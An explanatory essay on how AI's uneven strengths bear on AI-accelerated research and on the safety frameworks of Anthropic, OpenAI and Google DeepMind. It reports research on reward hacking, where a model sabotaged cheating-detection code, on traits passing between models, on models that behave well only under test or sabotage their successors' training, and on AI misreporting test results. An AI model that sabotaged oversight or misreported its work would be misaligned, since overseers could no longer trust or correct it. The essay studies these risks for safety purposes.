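### Effort goes where AI is weakest

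Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, gives a reason to expect some weaknesses to disappear quickly. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, who used it for a part of a system that lags behind and holds back the rest. When one weakness keeps an otherwise capable AI system from being useful, developers have a strong incentive to fix it, and the whole system can suddenly become much more useful once they do.

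The Pokémon runs included a small example of this. After two versions of Claude failed at the switches, the harness's developer added a tool for zooming in on parts of the screen, though Opus 4.7 turned out to see the switches without it. AI companies do this on a much larger scale. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for training models, says each environment takes one engineer about a week and is meant to correct one failure observed in a leading model.

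This approach works best when a failure is easy to measure, and a poor choice of research direction is hard to measure. Developers may therefore work on the worst of the measurable weaknesses and neglect the weakness that slows research most.

### Could a narrow system remove its own limits?

An AI system that was good only at improving algorithms might still find a way to fix weaknesses in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that progress on tasks that are easy to check will eventually spread to those that are harder to check.

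One way this could happen is through better sample efficiency, which means a model needs fewer examples to learn something. Suppose a model needs a million examples to learn a skill, but only 20,000 exist. If AI researchers found an algorithm that needed a fiftieth as many, the model could learn the skill from the existing examples. They could test the algorithm on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, even if they lacked the skills it would make possible. The algorithm could also remove many weaknesses at once, because it would help with every skill that had enough examples for the new method but too few for the old one.

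Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, replies that for most valuable tasks the useful examples don't exist, so using data fifty times more efficiently wouldn't help. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to do the work. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of games. He points out that there is no public archive of every step people took to raise money for a company or negotiate with a rebel group.

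He doubts that simulations could fill the gap. An AI company could train a model to win a simulated election, but it would need real elections to find out whether the model had learned anything useful. And some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers may not know what they would pay for a new product until they see it, so no simulation can contain the answer beforehand.

Reed takes his title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better and better scores on tests while learning little about the world outside. To become good at most jobs, it would have to do them, which would be slow and expensive.

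One response is that the AI doesn't need to know every job in advance. It could discover a method of learning on the job, as people do, and pick up the rest quickly once it had access to the world. Reed answers that AI researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems too strong, because programming, mathematics and games already provide a wide range of problems. A method that learned quickly from all of them would have a fair chance of working elsewhere, though it would still need to be tested in the real world.

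Recent results give each side some support. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had its widest lead over other models on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. Anthropic also used unpublished designs to test how well models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not specifically trained them for this task. That counts against the idea that AI becomes good only at what it has practised. But biologists had published a vast amount of relevant research, and laboratory measurements showed which predictions were right.

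A robotics experiment described on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page fits Reed's argument better. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team at tasks that people had completed with a robot dog less than a year earlier. It still struggled to make the robot move a beach ball precisely.

Even if Reed is right, AI research itself could accelerate. An AI company can get practice at AI research inside its own data centres, because every experiment and training run is a real attempt with a real result. Reed's doubts are about getting from there to a system that is superhuman at nearly everything, so they don't rule out an explosion in narrow capability.

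The speed of the step would depend partly on how much experience AI companies can collect. Many copies of a model can gather it at once, but that doesn't help much when each result takes years, as in many drug trials. Companies also can't always use the experience. Anthropic keeps records of business customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days but promises not to train new models on them. Reed suggests that AI companies might instead take over whole lines of business, one at a time, and collect the data themselves. He expects that to take time and a lot of money too.

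## How AI can be dangerous before its failures are fixed

An AI system can do serious harm without being good at most jobs and without setting off an intelligence explosion. A model that breaks into hospital computers is dangerous even if it can't help build a better model. AI progress can also become too fast for the people responsible for safety to keep up with, long before it becomes self-sustaining.

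### Less time to prepare

METR judged in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That pace is far short of an intelligence explosion, but it leaves about half as much time to prepare for each new ability.

Suppose a company expects that in two years its models could help design biological weapons, and it needs 18 months to build good safeguards. It has six months to spare. If its models start improving twice as fast, they will reach that point in one year, so the company must build the safeguards 1.5 times as fast. If AI speeds up the safety work only 1.2 times, the work takes 15 months and the safeguards arrive three months late.

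*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. AI's uneven strengths would widen this gap. When copies of Claude worked on an alignment problem with a clear score, they raised the score enormously, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A company could use AI like this to make much more progress on capability than on safety.

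Society's other responses may not speed up. Understanding what a new technology does and adapting to it already takes years. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues also point out that faster research could produce defences sooner. AI might be able to forecast attacks, or help build better tools for monitoring other AI systems, before it can do the worst damage.

Outsiders have even less time than release dates suggest. As Brinsa notes, a company's staff can use a new model to develop its successor while the public still knows only the previous one. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

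### One dangerous skill

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that June, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A model that is better only at exploiting flaws mainly threatens organisations that are slow to fix known ones.

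Hacking suits unreliable AI because an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt worked. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts can alert the defenders, so the odds are worse against a well-monitored network.

A model can also be very good at difficult programming while its research judgment remains poor. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

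In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework, in its upcoming Astra system, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This was a precaution rather than a finding that Astra had the ability. However, another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

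Companies worry about biological and chemical weapons for the same reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model could cross this threshold and still be very bad at choosing AI experiments.

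### Flaws that reach the next model

AI systems write code for training new models, grade other models' answers and filter training data. If they do this badly, the next model may be worse, possibly in a way that nobody notices.

The amount of AI-written work makes this harder to prevent. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its code each month, 1% of them contain a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 90% of those. Ten flaws a month get through. If AI lets the company make eight times as many changes of the same quality, 80 get through. To get back to ten, reviewers would have to catch 98.75% of the flaws while checking eight times as much code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say there is little data on how often AI's errors escape human review in practice.

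Models can also pass on tendencies through the text they produce. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and its stated preference for owls rose from 12% to more than 60%, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. But the effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so a successor trained from scratch may be much less exposed.

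Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a more worrying result in their discussion of AI errors. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in training, and the model then misbehaved elsewhere too. When they asked it to write code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. A model like this could weaken the tests meant to keep its successor from behaving dishonestly.

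The same experiment is also evidence that patching can work. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

Both experiments are good evidence that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next, but weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary development, because researchers deliberately planted a trait or gave the model the chance to cheat. Anthropic includes the possibility of flaws being passed on in its policy. It expects that AI sabotage is most likely to matter first inside AI companies, where models could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

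### Is a hallucination a misalignment?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for If Anyone Builds It that a hallucination is both a lack of knowledge and a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people want, though people often treat the two as separate problems. A lawyer who asks for a brief wants one that will hold up in court, but the model produces text that sounds like a confident lawyer.

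Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows what mechanism training has produced inside the model, only that its behaviour differs from what the user intended. They don't claim that the model wants to sound like a lawyer. Hallucination is clearly a misalignment in this broad sense, but so is the behaviour of any badly designed program, such as a spreadsheet with a wrong formula. Misalignment of this kind therefore doesn't imply that a system will resist its owner.

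Kalai and colleagues give reason to doubt that more knowledge alone will cure hallucination. More knowledge would be enough if ignorance were the only cause. But if training also rewards a confident guess over an honest "I don't know", a more knowledgeable model may guess less often but more convincingly. Claude Fable 5.2, which is knowledgeable but still prone to guessing, fits this description fairly well. Developers can change what training rewards, as Kalai and colleagues propose, so this kind of misalignment need not be permanent.

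Yudkowsky and Soares expect that once AI is much smarter, small differences between what it does and what people want will have huge consequences. Hallucination alone is weak evidence for that prediction, because inventing a citation takes no planning. But it shows that a company can sell a product to millions of people for years without getting it to do quite what users ask.

### Does unreliability protect people?

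If AI systems lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, they should also do so on long harmful ones. A plan to take over a company's computers or build a weapon may have many steps, and a single mistake could ruin or expose it. On this view, the failures that slow AI research also make disaster less likely while they last.

A model's errors give some protection against harmful plans, but only a limited amount. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and a model gets each right 95% of the time. The chance that it completes all of them without an error is 36%. But it may be able to test 15 of the steps in private and repeat them until they work, as it would in research. Then only the five steps it can't repeat, perhaps because someone would notice a failure, put the plan at risk, and the chance of success rises to 77%. The checks and retries that make an unreliable model useful to researchers can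 also make it useful to a criminal, or help it carry out a harmful plan of its own.

An AI can cause harm without carrying out a long plan. It might delete a hospital's records by mistake, or report that a safety test passed when it failed. Such accidents are more likely when a model is less reliable. A criminal can also use a model that can't complete a whole attack, if people can do the parts it does badly.

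Companies have relied on AI's weaknesses to argue that their models are safe. Under Anthropic's policy, the argument that its models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage may at first rely heavily on what they can't do. This is reasonable while the models' limits are clear, but those limits are getting harder to find. METR thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. But METR's tests weren't hard enough to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, so it also relied on the general trend and a little more information from Anthropic.

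AI's mistakes also stop protecting us as developers fix them. Developers are trying to make AI follow long plans without mistakes because customers and researchers want it to. Any general improvement in reliability would also make AI more reliable at carrying out harmful plans. A company that relies on its models' incompetence for safety therefore needs other safeguards in place before it fixes the incompetence.

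### Repairing failures as they appear

Many AI developers think it is unrealistic to demand that every failure be solved in advance. They would rather release systems that are safe enough, find out how they fail, and repair them. Jan Leike made this argument briefly in the GPT-4 era, when he was OpenAI's head of AI safety. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt in Scientific American, quotes him as saying that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world". In his view, solutions are either good enough or not, and how good they have to be depends on how the technology develops.

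OpenAI gave a fuller version of this argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). If AI develops through a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, then the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. The argument assumes the gradual development that Christiano expected, and is much weaker if capability jumps. Anthropic (2026) likewise said it based the third version of its safety policy on more than two years' experience, keeping what had worked and changing what hadn't.

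This approach has considerable advantages. Millions of users find failures that no test would have included, and developers can't fix failures that nobody has found. Patches can also make a dangerous skill harder to misuse without removing it. After restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

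Repairing failures after they occur works only if someone notices them, people survive them, and the repairs keep up with new models.

Many failures are easy to notice, such as a citation to a court case that anyone can look up and find doesn't exist. But sabotaged research code may look like an ordinary bug, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Even large changes can go unnoticed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. It also warned that, as Claude does more of the company's research, people might find parts of the work hard to understand and control.

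People can't learn from an AI failure that leaves no one able to respond. Hunt asked Leike what would happen if AI improved explosively before anyone had strong solutions. Leike replied, "You already know the answer to this question." Hunt concludes that imperfect safeguards are worse than useless because they encourage companies to keep building, and so AI development should stop while people debate what to do. This argument depends on AI becoming superintelligent almost overnight and then exploiting every gap in its safeguards. If progress is slower, an imperfect safeguard can buy time to build a better one. Even the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, thought that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, which he considered better than nothing.

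Repairs also have to keep pace with new releases. Suppose each new model brings 12 serious flaws and a company can fix two a month. If it releases a model every six months, it finishes the repairs just as the next model arrives. If it releases one every three months, six flaws from each model are left unfixed, which adds up to 24 after a year. AI could help with the repairs, as it already helps with research, but only if it is good at the kind of repair needed.

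Fixing failures after they happen is a sensible way to deal with invented citations and most bugs, but not with concealed sabotage or a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

### When Anthropic's policy applies

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy was to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still recommends strict protections for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

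Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a pace of AI progress, observed or expected, that is at least twice what it would be without significant help from AI and at least twice the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained without such help over three or more generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

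In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years of progress fit into one, and the combined effect grows 81-fold. A company could reach this threshold while its AI still failed at some research tasks.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first was about the company's direction and the second was about a single model. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed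 the threshold.

Including expectations can help a company respond in time, because benchmark scores reflect research it did months earlier. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgment well, because the company did not publish the forecasts behind it or say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Meeting the threshold doesn't stop development. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and regular risk reports with outside review. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. This monitoring is a very large-scale patch, and it depends partly on AI noticing what other AI has done wrong, which is unreliable if the two share a weakness. Anthropic recognises part of this problem and recommends very high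 standards of evidence at this stage, because AI may have produced much of the research used to judge its own safety.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Earlier in the year, METR had pressed Anthropic on the difference between accelerating research and fully automating it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, mainly because the model couldn't easily replace even entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate.

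Much of that evidence came from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical option was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 49% would have had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five employees at first chose a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them, which METR thought could have encouraged answers that implied less risk. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic still reported that no participant thought the model had met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no".

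METR's more important objection was that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself. AI might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still decided the overall direction. Research could then run many times as fast without any improvement in AI's ability to set that direction. A company that watched only for full automation would miss this acceleration.

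METR accepted that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, and much of its reassurance still came from the model's weaknesses. Opus 4.6's results in METR's own tests suggested that it couldn't automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it had done so in any important field.

By August, the argument had moved from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for acceleration. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. An acceleration threshold can work as a warning because a company can cross it while the immediate danger is still low, as METR thought Anthropic might have done.

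### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

The other two leading American developers also have thresholds for both acceleration and automation, but they set them differently.

| Company and version | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
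| OpenAI, "critical" level, April 2025 | A new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A research agent better than human scientists |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Could do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost |

OpenAI's acceleration threshold is far higher than Anthropic's. In Anthropic's example, making five normal years of progress in one would be a gain of about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold if the pace of progress doubled. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines, but an acceleration could clearly trigger Anthropic's policy long before it reached OpenAI's critical level.

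OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called "high", for a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the high level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. That difference matters because a model can speed up research inside a company, or damage it, without reaching the public. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

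*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for judging for itself whether it has crossed the line. OpenAI had outside organisations test GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but not for self-improvement. The article also says that OpenAI never defined what safeguards the critical level would require. If so, a company could reach that level and still have to decide, under great commercial pressure, which safeguards it had promised.

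Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now treats AI research and misalignment together, which is sensible if a flawed model can influence its successor. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies protections before models reach its critical levels and also considers the risks of large-scale use inside the company. In April 2026 it added earlier "tracked" levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers these an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

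### Measuring errors as well as speed

People can tell from a doubled pace of progress that they have less time, but not whether reviewers are missing errors or whether safety research is keeping up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore propose 14 measures that cover oversight as well as progress.

To see whether safety is falling behind, companies could test AI separately on safety and capabilities research, and ask both teams how much it helps them. They could also record how many researchers they employ, how they divide computing power, and how much of their research budget goes on computing power rather than people. Employees often misjudge how much AI helps them, so their answers could mislead, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey suggests. Randomised trials would be more reliable but take far more effort.

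To find out whether people are still in control, companies could track which important decisions AI makes, what permissions it has, and how researchers spend their time. They could count incidents in which AI tries to evade oversight. They could also re-examine old work for errors that reviewers missed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider this last measure one of the most laborious, but it would most directly show whether flaws are reaching the next model.

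The measures are more useful together. Using AI for more high-stakes decisions might be harmless if its work is getting better. But if companies were also finding more defects in its work, Chan, Padarath and colleagues would be seriously concerned. They suggest that companies report some of the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. That could ease the secrecy problem METR encountered at Anthropic.
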